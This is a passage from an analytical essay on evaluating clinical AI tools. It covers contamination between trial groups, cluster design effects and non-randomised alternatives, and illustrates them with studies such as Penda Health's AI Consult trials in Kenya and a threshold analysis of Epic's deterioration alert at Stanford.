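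A newer complication is that clinicians in the comparison group may use chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a general framework not specific to medicine, lists unsanctioned use of AI models by control groups among the threats to such trials. This use is not a problem if clinicians already consult chatbots and the hospital wants to know what the new tool would add to current practice. But if they turn to chatbots only because the trial has denied them the tool, the hospital is comparing the tool with a practice that exists only because of the trial. Chatbot use matters for retraining in either case, because the held-out records then reflect another model's advice.

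### Clinicians who see only some of their alerts

Hiding alerts for some of a clinician's patients may also change how the clinician responds to the alerts that remain. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this possibility. Each decision-maker has a default decision for every case, and the tool recommends one. When the two differ, the decision-maker follows the recommendation with probability J, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. In their "treatment exposure" model, with its simplest (linear) form,

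J = b + a·z

Here z is the share of past cases in which the decision-maker saw a recommendation, b is the baseline responsiveness, and a is the increase in responsiveness as z goes from 0 to 1. The rationale is that people prefer a consistent routine, so they may ignore a tool that appears only occasionally.

Let ρ be the average difference between the recommended decision and the default one. If the tool recommends treating 40% of patients and clinicians would treat 30% on their own, ρ is 0.1. Showing the recommendation then raises the treatment rate by ρ × J.

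Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4. Clinicians who see every recommendation have a responsiveness of 0.7, and the tool raises the treatment rate by 0.07 (seven percentage points). In a trial that hides half the recommendations at random, responsiveness is 0.5 and the measured effect is 0.05. The gap of 0.02 equals a·ρ/2, the general formula that Raji and Liu prove for this comparison. The trial correctly measures the tool's effect when clinicians see half the recommendations, but understates the effect of full use by more than a quarter.

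A smaller holdout reduces this error. If the hospital hides one recommendation in ten, responsiveness is 0.66 and the measured effect is 0.066. But clinicians who see nine alerts in ten have more opportunities to learn from them, which may increase contamination among the patients whose alerts are hidden.

A trial can also overestimate the effect of full use. In a second model, clinicians can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, and their responsiveness falls as they see more of them. With the same numbers and a tool that labels half of all patients high-risk, responsiveness is 0.1 under full use and 0.2 when the hospital hides half the recommendations, so the measured effect is 0.02, while full use would produce 0.01. In a third model, responsiveness falls as decision-makers notice more of the tool's mistakes. A hospital therefore can't tell in advance whether a trial that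 hides half the alerts will underestimate or overestimate the effect of full use.

Raji and Liu tested the models on semi-synthetic data from bail hearings, not clinical data. The real cases came from an experiment in Wisconsin in which one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases only. Raji and Liu assigned these cases to simulated judges who followed the models' rules. Varying how often each simulated judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to tenfold for non-white women but made little difference for white men. The simulated judges followed the models by construction, so the exercise shows how large the bias could be if people behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

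The bias is also easy to miss. The investigators in the original bail experiment tested for spillover by checking whether the order of cases mattered, and found none. Raji and Liu point out that reordering cases doesn't change the overall share of cases with a visible score, so the test could not have detected this bias.

Experimenters in economics often deal with such effects by randomising at two levels. A hospital could randomly assign clinicians to see all, half or none of their alerts, and then choose at random which alerts to hide from those who see half.

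| Invented figures: flagged patients treated within an hour | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who see no alerts | – | 30% |
| Clinicians who see half their alerts | 50% | 36% |
| Clinicians who see all their alerts | 54% | – |

Among clinicians who see half their alerts, the alert appears to raise prompt treatment by 14 percentage points. The difference between clinicians who see every alert and those who see none is 24 points. The hospital can also explain the ten-point gap between these estimates. Six points come from learning, since clinicians who see some alerts promptly treat 36% of the patients whose alerts are hidden, compared with 30% among clinicians who see no alerts. The other four come from a weaker response to alerts that appear only half the time.

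### The cost of keeping groups apart

Assigning whole clusters makes each patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician or clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If each cluster has m patients, the number of patients needed rises by the design effect:

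design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intracluster correlation

With an intracluster correlation of 0.02, clusters of 50 patients almost double the required sample size (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98), and clusters of 200 increase it about fivefold.

Contamination also increases the sample size a trial needs. If the comparison group gets 30% of the tool's effect, the difference between the groups shrinks to 70% of its true size. The number of patients needed varies with the inverse square of that difference, so it is multiplied by 1/0.7², or about 2. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, compared this increase with the one caused by cluster randomisation, and argued that cluster randomisation is often the wrong way to deal with contamination. In one of his examples, a trial needs 116 participants with no contamination, 236 with 30% contamination, and 230 if it instead randomises clusters of 50 with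 an intracluster correlation of 0.02.

He also reworked the sample size calculation for a published trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease. If the investigators had randomised individuals, they would have needed 1,282 participants to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%. They randomised general practices instead and planned for 2,000 participants. By randomising 2,000 individuals, they could have detected a fall of seven points rather than nine, and so tolerated about 20% contamination.

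Torgerson concluded that cluster trials need fewer participants than individually randomized trials only where contamination exceeds 30%. That threshold suits clusters of about 50, but it varies considerably with cluster size. The last column below gives the contamination level at which the two designs need the same number of participants.

| Patients per cluster (correlation 0.02) | Design effect | Equally costly leakage |
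|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 4% |
| 20 | 1.38 | 15% |
| 50 | 1.98 | 29% |
| 200 | 4.98 | 55% |

Holding out individual clinicians therefore adds little to the required sample size when each has only a few eligible patients. Holding out large wards or hospitals adds much more, and is worthwhile only if most of the tool's effect would otherwise spread to the comparison group.

A larger sample makes a diluted effect easier to detect but does not restore its size. If a tool prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients and control patients get 30% of that benefit, the estimate will be seven however many patients the trial includes, and managers may decide that seven is not worth the cost. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, note that analysts can correct the estimate if they have measured the contamination accurately.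 In this example, they would divide by 0.7. The correction suits a trial where records show which control patients received the treatment. It is much harder to apply to an alert, because no record shows that a doctor checked a patient's kidneys out of a habit learned from the alert.

Like Torgerson, Hemming and Taljaard nonetheless prefer to randomise individuals where possible, and the smallest workable clusters otherwise. They argue this mainly because contamination predictably shrinks the measured effect, whereas biased recruitment in a cluster trial can distort it in either direction. In the counselling trial, almost twice as many people joined the control group as the counselling group, and those who joined the counselling group were less likely to smoke at the outset. The argument is weaker for clinical AI tools, because automatic enrolment avoids biased recruitment and diverted attention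 makes contamination less predictable than Hemming and Taljaard assume.

Simulations reported in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* also favoured individual randomisation, which gave more statistical power than cluster randomisation in most situations, despite contamination. Cluster trials did not reliably reduce bias, and in some scenarios they were more biased.

Assigning whole clinicians to groups is convenient in a clinic where one person handles the whole visit, but awkward in a hospital. Pletcher and colleagues note that hospital doctors cover one another's patients at night, teams change, and one patient may see several clinicians from both groups. In their trial of standard orders for lung disease, they considered randomising admitting teams but found that the record system did not fully specify who belonged to which team. They randomised hospital stays instead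 and planned to account for contamination in the analysis.

### Holding out clinicians for a year

In December 2016, Aurora Health Care, a large health system in Wisconsin, introduced alerts about unnecessary scans but withheld the alerts from half its clinicians. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 3,511 doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians who could order scans. The tool used fixed rules to score each order for an expensive scan from 1 to 9, and showed an alert when the score was below 7 and a better option existed. It also scored the orders of clinicians in the comparison group but never showed them the result.

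Over a year, the alerts reduced the orders they targeted by 1.1 per clinician, or about 6%. The investigators looked for signs that clinicians with alerts had asked nurses or colleagues without alerts to place their orders, or that patients had shifted between the two groups of clinicians, and found none. The reduction was also similar in emergency departments, where clinicians with and without alerts often work in teams, and in outpatient clinics, where they more often work alone. If clinicians had passed on much of what they learned from the alerts, the effect should have been smaller in emergency departments.

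A small amount of contamination could still have gone undetected. Clinicians without alerts placed targeted orders at a rate of 17.7 a year before the trial and 17.0 during it. This fall of 0.7 orders is not trivial compared with the measured effect of 1.1, and it could reflect a general trend over time or learning from colleagues.

The trial also offers a loose clinical check on Raji and Liu's exposure model. Alerts cut targeted orders by about 36% among the clinicians who had placed the fewest beforehand, and by about 7% among those who had placed the most. So clinicians who rarely saw alerts did not seem to ignore them. But the differences between subgroups could be due to chance, and clinicians who order few scans differ in other ways from those who order many.

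### Two evaluations of one assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, an assistant based on a large language model, in two successive randomised evaluations. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have completed a three-year diploma and a supervised internship. AI Consult reads what the officer types during a visit and checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for more serious ones, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

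*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first evaluation, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software ran in silent mode for the other half.

Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the assistant rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. The assistant also led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the assistant and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

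The investigators used the stored responses to look for learning. They measured the share of visits that "started red", meaning that the first check of at least one part of the visit, such as the treatment, produced a red response. During the study, this share fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the assistant and stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the assistant had therefore begun to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, but this learning did not visibly spread to colleagues at the same clinics.

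These figures also allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if Penda had randomised patients. By the end, about 20% of visits with the assistant finished with a red response unresolved, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Nearly nine in ten of the comparison group's visits that started red therefore seem to have stayed red. At that rate, if trained clinicians had treated patients without seeing the alerts, about 35% of visits would have started red and perhaps 30% would have finished red. Contamination would have halved the measured difference, from 20 points to ten, and the study would have needed four times as many patients. The calculation assumes that every visit that finished red also started red, and it relies on the software's own ratings, but it suggests that holding out clinicians was the right choice for this tool.

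Some visits involved clinicians from both groups, mainly because of shift changes. The investigators excluded these 1,166 visits, but some contamination between clinicians was still possible. One clinician reported that better notes had had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Penda's leaders also discussed real red alerts with clinic teams in teaching sessions, so clinicians without the assistant could have learned from them.

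*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second and more demanding evaluation. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that did not identify the patient's group.

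Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not, so the crude odds of failure were about 8% higher with the assistant. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a benefit.

The likely explanation is that the mix of facilities differed greatly between the two groups. The Zimmerman facility contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the assistant and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline facility contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

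| Invented figures | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The assistant lowers failures by a quarter at each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the assistant, because three-quarters of the patients seen with it attend the clinic where failures are more common. Agweyu and colleagues' model compares patients largely within facilities, which removes most of this distortion. It also allows for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with unusual failure rates count for less than they do in the crude totals. The investigators do not explain the reversal themselves.

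The first evaluation largely avoided this imbalance by splitting clinicians within each clinic. The second evaluation's investigators describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention balancing by facility. A holdout with about 100 clinicians should balance the groups by site before it starts, so that the result depends less on the model.

Agweyu and colleagues report that estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favoured the assistant. Their model pulls each facility's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each facility had been estimated separately. The trial's results are compatible with a substantial benefit and with none. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so a smaller improvement would have been easy to miss.

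To prevent contamination, Agweyu and colleagues tied the assistant to each officer's login, and officers worked alone in consulting rooms. A configuration error briefly gave some comparison officers access, affecting 45 visits. Another 306 visits involved more than one officer. The main analysis excluded 254 visits in which the patient's exposure was uncertain. These measures deal with direct access to the assistant, but the investigators acknowledge that they could not fully prevent officers from exchanging ideas, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

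Earlier exposure may have mattered more. The first evaluation ended on 18 April 2025, and the second began enrolling patients on 22 April in the same network with an almost identical assistant. If the investigators assigned officers afresh, roughly half the comparison group had been using the assistant until a few days before. Penda had also offered an older version on request since February 2024, and clinicians had used it in about 60% of visits. Any lasting habits officers formed while using either version would have reduced the difference between the groups. The assistant was switched off for comparison officers, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report any hidden alerts, which would have shown whether those officers already avoided the mistakes it flags. They also do not report whether the officers used public chatbots.

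Agweyu and colleagues allowed for a design effect of 1.5, with about 90 patients per officer. Randomising individual patients would have required the same increase in sample size if 18% of the effect had leaked between patients of the same officer. If half the effect would have leaked, as the first evaluation suggests, randomising officers required a much smaller sample.

### When the evaluators also deliver the intervention

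In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomised all 66 senior emergency physicians who regularly worked at two hospitals at the University of California, San Diego. A language model read the records of their sepsis patients at discharge and assessed whether the care met SEP-1, a 63-step quality measure that American hospitals must report. Physicians in the feedback group received an email about every case, with either congratulations or an explanation of what they had missed, and sometimes a telephone call as well.

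Physicians in the comparison group received the same kind of feedback only if the hospital selected their case for public reporting. It selected 20 cases a month across the whole health system, and the feedback came three to four months after discharge. The trial lasted seven months, so a few of these physicians probably received feedback before it ended, which would have slightly narrowed the difference between the groups.

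Care met the measure in 82.9% of cases in the feedback group and 70.1% in the comparison group. In both groups, the model assessed each case, then three members of the study team reviewed it and made the final decision. One of the three, the medical director of the sepsis programme, also telephoned physicians in the feedback group. Boussina and colleagues call the trial single-blind, but they do not describe hiding the physicians' groups from the reviewers. A reviewer who had advised a physician on how to document a case might read that physician's next note more generously. The model and the reviewers agreed in 92% of cases, which limits how much the reviewers could have shifted the result, but the reviewers' decisions in the other 8% could still account for some of the 13-point gap.

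The larger problem is that physicians in the feedback group had learnt what earns credit in the assessment, which blinding the reviewers would not have solved. The groups differed most on a step that requires physicians either to give certain patients a large volume of intravenous fluid or to document why a patient should have less, for example because of heart failure. Physicians failed this step in 3 of 180 cases with feedback and 16 of 121 without. Among patients who needed the fluid decision, 74.0% in the feedback group and 66.7% in the comparison group received the full volume, a difference that could be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues accept that better documentation may explain much of the improvement. Deaths within 30 days were slightly more common in the feedback group (13.9% against 10.7%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

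The feedback group also had one and a half times as many patients as the comparison group, although each began with 33 physicians. The investigators attribute this to shift patterns and physician departures. Feedback may also have contributed by changing how readily physicians recorded a sepsis diagnosis, which helped determine which patients the trial included. If so, the two groups of patients would not be fully comparable.

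Trainee doctors were the most obvious route of contamination because they worked under physicians in both groups and could carry advice from one to the other. At one hospital, trainees provided more than 95% of care, and feedback improved compliance by about nine points. At the second, trainees and other supervised staff provided about half of care, and the improvement was about 16 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the first hospital had only 112 assessed cases.

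The physicians who remained in the analysis had about six patients each, and the intracluster correlation was 0.018. The design effect was therefore about 1.08, so separating the groups by physician increased the required sample size by only about 8%.

### Holding out whole practices

UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania, went one level higher and randomised 181 primary care practices. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each week, a machine-learned model estimates the risk that a patient recently prescribed an opioid will overdose in the next three months. Clinicians in one group of practices see a flag in the records of high-risk patients. Those in a second group also receive prompts to prescribe naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and requests to justify risky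 opioid prescriptions. Those in the third group see no alerts, and their patients enter the trial at the visit where one would have appeared.

Gellad and colleagues randomised practices rather than patients or clinicians to limit contamination. A doctor in a practice without the tool has no colleagues there who receive its prompts. But some clinicians work at more than one practice, so the investigators also plan to analyse patients by what they were actually exposed to. That analysis loses some of the protection of randomisation, because clinicians who work at several practices may differ from those who work at only one.

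They also plan to measure "off-target" effects by comparing patients who never trigger an alert across the three groups. Any difference must come from changes in how clinicians or practices work. If doctors who see alerts also prescribe more safely to low-risk patients, they have probably learnt from the tool. If those patients fare worse, clinicians may be paying them less attention. This comparison is impossible in a trial that hides alerts for some patients of every clinician, because every clinician is exposed to the tool. In SCREEN, it would be possible only between wards at different stages of the rollout.

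Randomising practices required few extra patients here because each practice had few eligible patients. For their calculations, the investigators combined small practices into 99 units of about eight patients each and assumed a correlation of 0.01, which gives a design effect of about 1.07. If a tool flagged 200 patients per unit, the same correlation would give a design effect of about 3.

The main outcome is a three-point score for safer prescribing after four months, with one point each for naloxone, a moderate opioid dose, and no overlapping prescription for a benzodiazepine sedative. An order for naloxone earns a point even if the patient never collects it, so the score partly measures whether doctors accepted the prompt. Overdoses are too rare for a trial of about 800 patients to compare reliably. The investigators planned to measure the score after six months but shortened the period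 because the record system changed unexpectedly. They expect results by mid-2027.

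## What can be learned without an unexposed group

Randomised trials and holdouts withhold the tool from some patients, at least for a while, and many hospitals cannot or will not do this. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) note that hundreds of hospitals already use the Epic Deterioration Index, and that cost, technical difficulties and ethical concerns may make a trial impractical. A hospital that has the tool on every ward would have to take it away from some patients. If the tool warns of cardiac arrest, managers may be unwilling to risk even one avoidable death.

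Many trials are also too slow to keep up with changes in the models. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time developers may have replaced the model. They also believe that a change in medicine like the 2016 revision of the international definition of sepsis would ruin any trial under way at the time.

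The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. If a definition changes during a parallel trial, the change need not favour either group. Trials can also be short, as Penda's first evaluation of its assistant took less than three months. A hospital can randomise access to a tool while developers keep updating it, and so measure the combined effect of the tool and its updates.

Hospitals that still decide against randomising have several substitutes, each of which relies on a different assumption.

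| Substitute | Who stands in for unexposed patients | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Earlier patients on the same wards | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed |
| Staggered rollout without random order | Patients at sites that have not started yet | Start dates are unrelated to how each site's outcomes would have changed anyway |
| Comparison around the alert threshold | Patients whose scores fell just short of an alert | Patients just above and just below the threshold differ only in the alert |
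| Threshold comparison for a changing model | Patients with similar scores under every version of the model who did not get the intervention | As above, and similar patients would have similar outcomes whenever they arrived |

### Earlier patients as the comparison

Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland built a sepsis programme around an algorithm called HERACLES. After patients leave hospital, HERACLES classifies each six-hour stretch of their stay as no sepsis, possible sepsis or confirmed sepsis. Dashboards then show wards how well they recognise and treat sepsis. The programme also trains staff and gives them a standard treatment pathway.

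Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, analysed hospital stays from 2020 to 2024. Among patients who stayed only on programme wards and whom HERACLES flagged as having sepsis, in-hospital mortality fell from 20.5% to 15.3%. But the share of programme-ward-only patients who were flagged rose from 4.3% to 5.2%, so deaths among flagged patients fell from about 88 to 79 per 10,000 stays. That is a per-stay reduction of 10%, compared with the 26% fall in mortality among flagged patients. Deaths among unflagged patients rose slightly, and overall mortality fell only from about 1.70% to 1.65%. Among patients who spent any part of their stay on a programme ward, the flagged share was steady and overall mortality fell from about 3.1% to 2.9%.

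HERACLES therefore helps determine which cases the hospital uses to judge the programme. If the programme leads staff to order more blood tests, the algorithm has more abnormal results to work with and may flag milder cases. Diagnosis codes are no more reliable for identifying cases. The share of stays with a sepsis code more than doubled on programme wards, and Despraz and colleagues estimate that one year's increase was worth an extra 250,000 Swiss francs to the hospital.

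Their statistical model includes calendar year but has no term for the programme. It estimates a steady trend across all five years, although the first ward joined only in November 2021 and the emergency department in June 2023. If mortality was already falling for other reasons, the model would give the same result.

Evaluators can try to remove such trends by subtracting the change on wards without the tool, a method called difference-in-differences. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes two examples. The evaluation of CHARTwatch compared general medical wards with specialist wards that had no alerts, and an American study compared 94 nursing homes whose record system had an AI feature with 124 that used the same system without it. This method does use unexposed patients, but nobody assigned them at random, so evaluators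 must assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

That assumption is hard to defend in Lausanne. Mortality among flagged patients on wards outside the programme rose from 6.5% to 11.7%, so subtracting this change would double the programme's apparent benefit from about five percentage points to about ten. But those wards treated mainly orthopaedic, cardiovascular, neurological and cancer patients, and mortality among their flagged patients was initially a third of that among flagged patients on the programme's wards. Despraz and colleagues acknowledge that the outside wards were not a proper control.

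Combining many before-and-after studies does not remove a bias they share. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pooled 11 studies of conventional early warning scores and found 21% lower odds of death. Eight of the 11 compared patients only with earlier patients, and the review rated the evidence as low-certainty.

### Hospitals that start at different times

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied the alert being tested in VITAL-MD, but at three smaller South Korean hospitals without rapid response teams. The hospitals introduced it at different times, and the order was not randomised. The analysis covered 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025. After the alert was introduced, ward cardiac arrests fell from 0.14% to 0.12% of admissions, and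 in-hospital deaths fell from 1.26% to 1.05%. After adjustment, the reductions were 21% for arrests and 15% for deaths.

A staggered rollout is better than a before-and-after comparison only if the analysis compares hospitals with and without the tool over the same months. In this study, the two groups overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so the investigators left calendar year out of their main model. The analysis is therefore mostly a before-and-after comparison in three hospitals.

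Another analysis matched patients within the same hospital and calendar year. The reduction in deaths remained (risk ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.57 to 0.89), but the reduction in arrests became very uncertain (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32). Two patients from the same hospital and year can differ in exposure only if the hospital switched during that year, so even the matched patients came from different months.

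The size of the mortality reduction is also a reason for doubt. If the alert lowered mortality by 15%, it prevented about 170 deaths. Only 1,240 patients reached the alert threshold while it was in use, so it would have saved one life for every seven patients who triggered an alert, even though staff were not required to respond. The corresponding estimate is only about 30 ward arrests prevented. Some of the benefit could have come from scores below the threshold, which staff could also see, but changes in patients or in other care are at least as likely an explanation.

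There is some evidence of such changes. After the hospitals adopted the alert, patients had slightly more recorded illness, yet the share whose vital signs produced an alert-level score fell from 1.9% to 1.3%. Staff may have prevented some patients from deteriorating, or the patients may have been less ill than their records suggest. A national disruption of health care in 2024 also overlapped almost entirely with the period after one hospital adopted the alert. Kim and colleagues argue that one national event is unlikely to explain improvements at three hospitals with different start dates, but they accept that their results do not show that the alert caused those improvements.

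### Patients just below the threshold

An alert threshold creates a natural comparison. If staff receive an alert at a score of 65, a patient who reaches 65.1 gets one and a patient who peaks at 64.9 does not, although their risks are almost the same. Analysts fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it. The gap between the lines at 65 estimates the alert's effect:

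effect at 65 = expected outcome just above 65 − expected outcome just below 65

A regression discontinuity design compares patients whose scores fall just above the alert threshold with patients whose scores fall just below it. It assumes that risk would have changed smoothly across the threshold without the alert, but the two groups need not be alike overall. The assumption fails if staff can raise the scores of patients who worry them above the threshold.

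Gallo and colleagues applied the design to the Epic Deterioration Index on four medical units at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software calculated a score from 31 measurements. When the score reached 65, it alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist. The main analysis used only the patients whose highest score was within seven points of this threshold, about 950 of 9,938.

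The alert lowered the risk of an escalation (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). The interval included zero when the investigators widened the range to more than nine points on either side. There was no clear difference in hospital deaths, which were an estimated 0.4 percentage points lower (interval 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher).

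Two parts of this outcome are staff decisions, and a meeting between nurse and doctor might replace a call to the rapid response team without making the patient any healthier. The comparison also used each patient's highest score, which the alert can change. A patient who would have reached 80 might instead peak at 66 because of early treatment. The analysis would then count this very sick patient among those just above the threshold, making the alert look less effective than it is. Gallo and colleagues saw no unusual cluster of scores just above the threshold.

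Their most persuasive check repeated the analysis on unexposed patients, whose scores the software had calculated silently, before the rollout or on other units. If patients above and below 65 differed for some reason unrelated to the alert, the gap should have appeared among these patients too. The estimate was 2.7 points in the opposite direction and compatible with zero. A hospital that never ran its tool silently could not make this check.

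Even a sound threshold comparison measures the effect only for patients close to the threshold, so it cannot show whether an alert helps a patient who scores 90. Contamination can also shrink the measured difference, because the same staff look after patients on both sides of the threshold.

The comparison becomes harder when developers keep updating the model, because two patients who both score 12% under different versions may have little else in common. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose recalculating each patient's score under every version and threshold the hospital has used. They call these scores counterfactual risks. Analysts then model outcomes for treated and untreated patients as a function of all these scores, and predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.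 Finally, they average the difference among patients whose current score is near the value of interest.

Updates to a tool can help by creating new comparisons. For example, if the threshold for intervention rises from 10% to 15%, a patient with a 12% risk gets the intervention before the change, and a similar patient goes without it afterward. But the method's proof assumes that outcomes depend only on a patient's characteristics, treatment and chance. Because the two patients arrive at different times, a secular trend could bias the estimate. The proof also assumes that treating one patient does not affect another's outcome, so it does not allow for contamination.

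Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, with patient characteristics from an American health survey and invented outcomes. In one, a prevention programme could accept 30% of patients, so the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. When developers recalibrated the model itself, the estimate was 13.2 points, but the true effect was 9.0. The researchers recommend a waiting period before the first update and infrequent, gradual changes afterwards. A hospital would also have to archive every version of the model and the data needed to recalculate old scores.

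### Patients whose alerts nobody acted on

The comparison group in the earlier South Korean study of the same cardiac arrest alert should not count as a substitute for an unexposed group. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, the "usual care" group consisted of patients whom staff neither reassessed nor treated within 24 hours of an alert.

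Those patients were exposed to the tool. All staff could see their scores in the record, and the rapid response team reviewed every patient who triggered an alert. Doctors may have looked at a patient, read the score and decided that nothing needed to change. That decision is one of the tool's effects. If a false sense of security or a distracting alert harmed some of these patients, the study would attribute the harm to usual care and make the tool look better.

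Survival can also create a difference, because patients enter the response group only if they avoid cardiac arrest until someone responds. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025) describe this as immortal time bias in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*. People receive the intervention because they have survived long enough to get it, which can be mistaken for the intervention improving survival. This bias is especially likely in studies of conditions that kill quickly.

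Suppose responding to alerts has no effect, and 16 of the study's 46 cardiac arrests happened before anyone could respond. All 16 would fall into the "usual care" group. If the other 30 arrests were split evenly, the totals would be 15 and 31, as observed. The true number of early arrests may be smaller, but 16 would be enough to produce the entire difference between the groups. The study's survival curves have a related flaw. They start at the response for one group and at the alert for the other, so they leave out the hours between alert and response for the first group only.

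Clinical judgement and staffing also made the two groups differ. Patients in the response group looked sicker when the alert fired, which would make the tool look less effective. Those in the other group were two years older on average and in worse condition on admission, and many arrived when the response team was off duty. The team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so the comparison is partly between working hours and nights or weekends. The investigators adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the hour of the alert, and they could not obtain data on patients' other illnesses.

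In the same study, outcomes were ten times worse when staff responded 20 to 24 hours after an alert than when they responded within four hours. A response that late may well be a reaction to the patient's collapse, so this difference could appear even if responding faster doesn't save lives.

The investigators calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. A factor linked to both the response and cardiac arrest by a risk ratio of 3.1 could account for the whole reduction, and a ratio of about 1.5 could make it statistically inconclusive. Night-time staffing could plausibly be that strong. The E-value also addresses only confounding, not immortal time bias.

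Other evaluations make the same comparison. An American sepsis study compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not, and Taj and colleagues rated it at serious risk of bias because promptness is not random. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite the South Korean study as a large controlled trial that showed a 35% reduction in mortality, a figure based on 24 deaths in one group and 41 in the other.

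### Monitoring, and when a warning should lead to a trial

Hospitals can also monitor a tool continuously. Fosset and colleagues distinguish three activities that people often run together:

- Performance monitoring tracks the model: whether its predictions match outcomes, how many alerts it produces, whether its input data have changed and whether it works equally well for different groups.
- Clinical impact monitoring tracks patients, for example their deaths, complications and length of stay. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the tool caused.
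- Scientific evidence generation estimates the tool's effect, through a trial or another causal method.

Good results in one type of evaluation do not guarantee good results in another. A model can remain accurate after staff have stopped acting on its alerts. Its benefit then disappears, but performance monitoring detects no problem. Clinicians can also protect patients from a deteriorating model by ignoring it.

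Fosset and colleagues propose rules for moving from monitoring to a trial. If predictions drift but stay within preset limits and patients seem unaffected, the hospital continues monitoring. If performance falls in a way that might harm patients, it pauses the tool or restores an earlier version for the affected group. It then runs a trial, such as a stepped-wedge rollout, that measures both the corrected model's performance and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in how medicine defines or treats the disease, the hospital pauses the tool completely and runs a full trial before using it again. Each hospital sets its own numerical limits.

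These rules are sensible for faults in data or software, but a successful alert can also trigger them by preventing the outcomes the model predicted. Fosset and colleagues describe this feedback, yet in their worked example, a sepsis model's predictions drift for patients aged 70 or over, and the hospital switches off alerts for those patients. It finds that a workflow change has altered the timing of the input data, recalibrates the model, runs it silently for seven days and restores it. If staff response had caused the drift, recalibrating on exposed patients would have been naive updating.

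The pause could provide better data because older patients are unexposed while alerts are off. In another example, Fosset and colleagues suggest retraining on data from such a period. The hospital would then have a temporary holdout, although one created in response to a problem and without random assignment.

They also recommend reweighting patients statistically to correct for differences between those who did and did not receive AI-guided care. This requires both groups to include some patients of every kind. If every patient has the tool, there are no unexposed patients to reweight, and the analysis can at best compare different responses to alerts.

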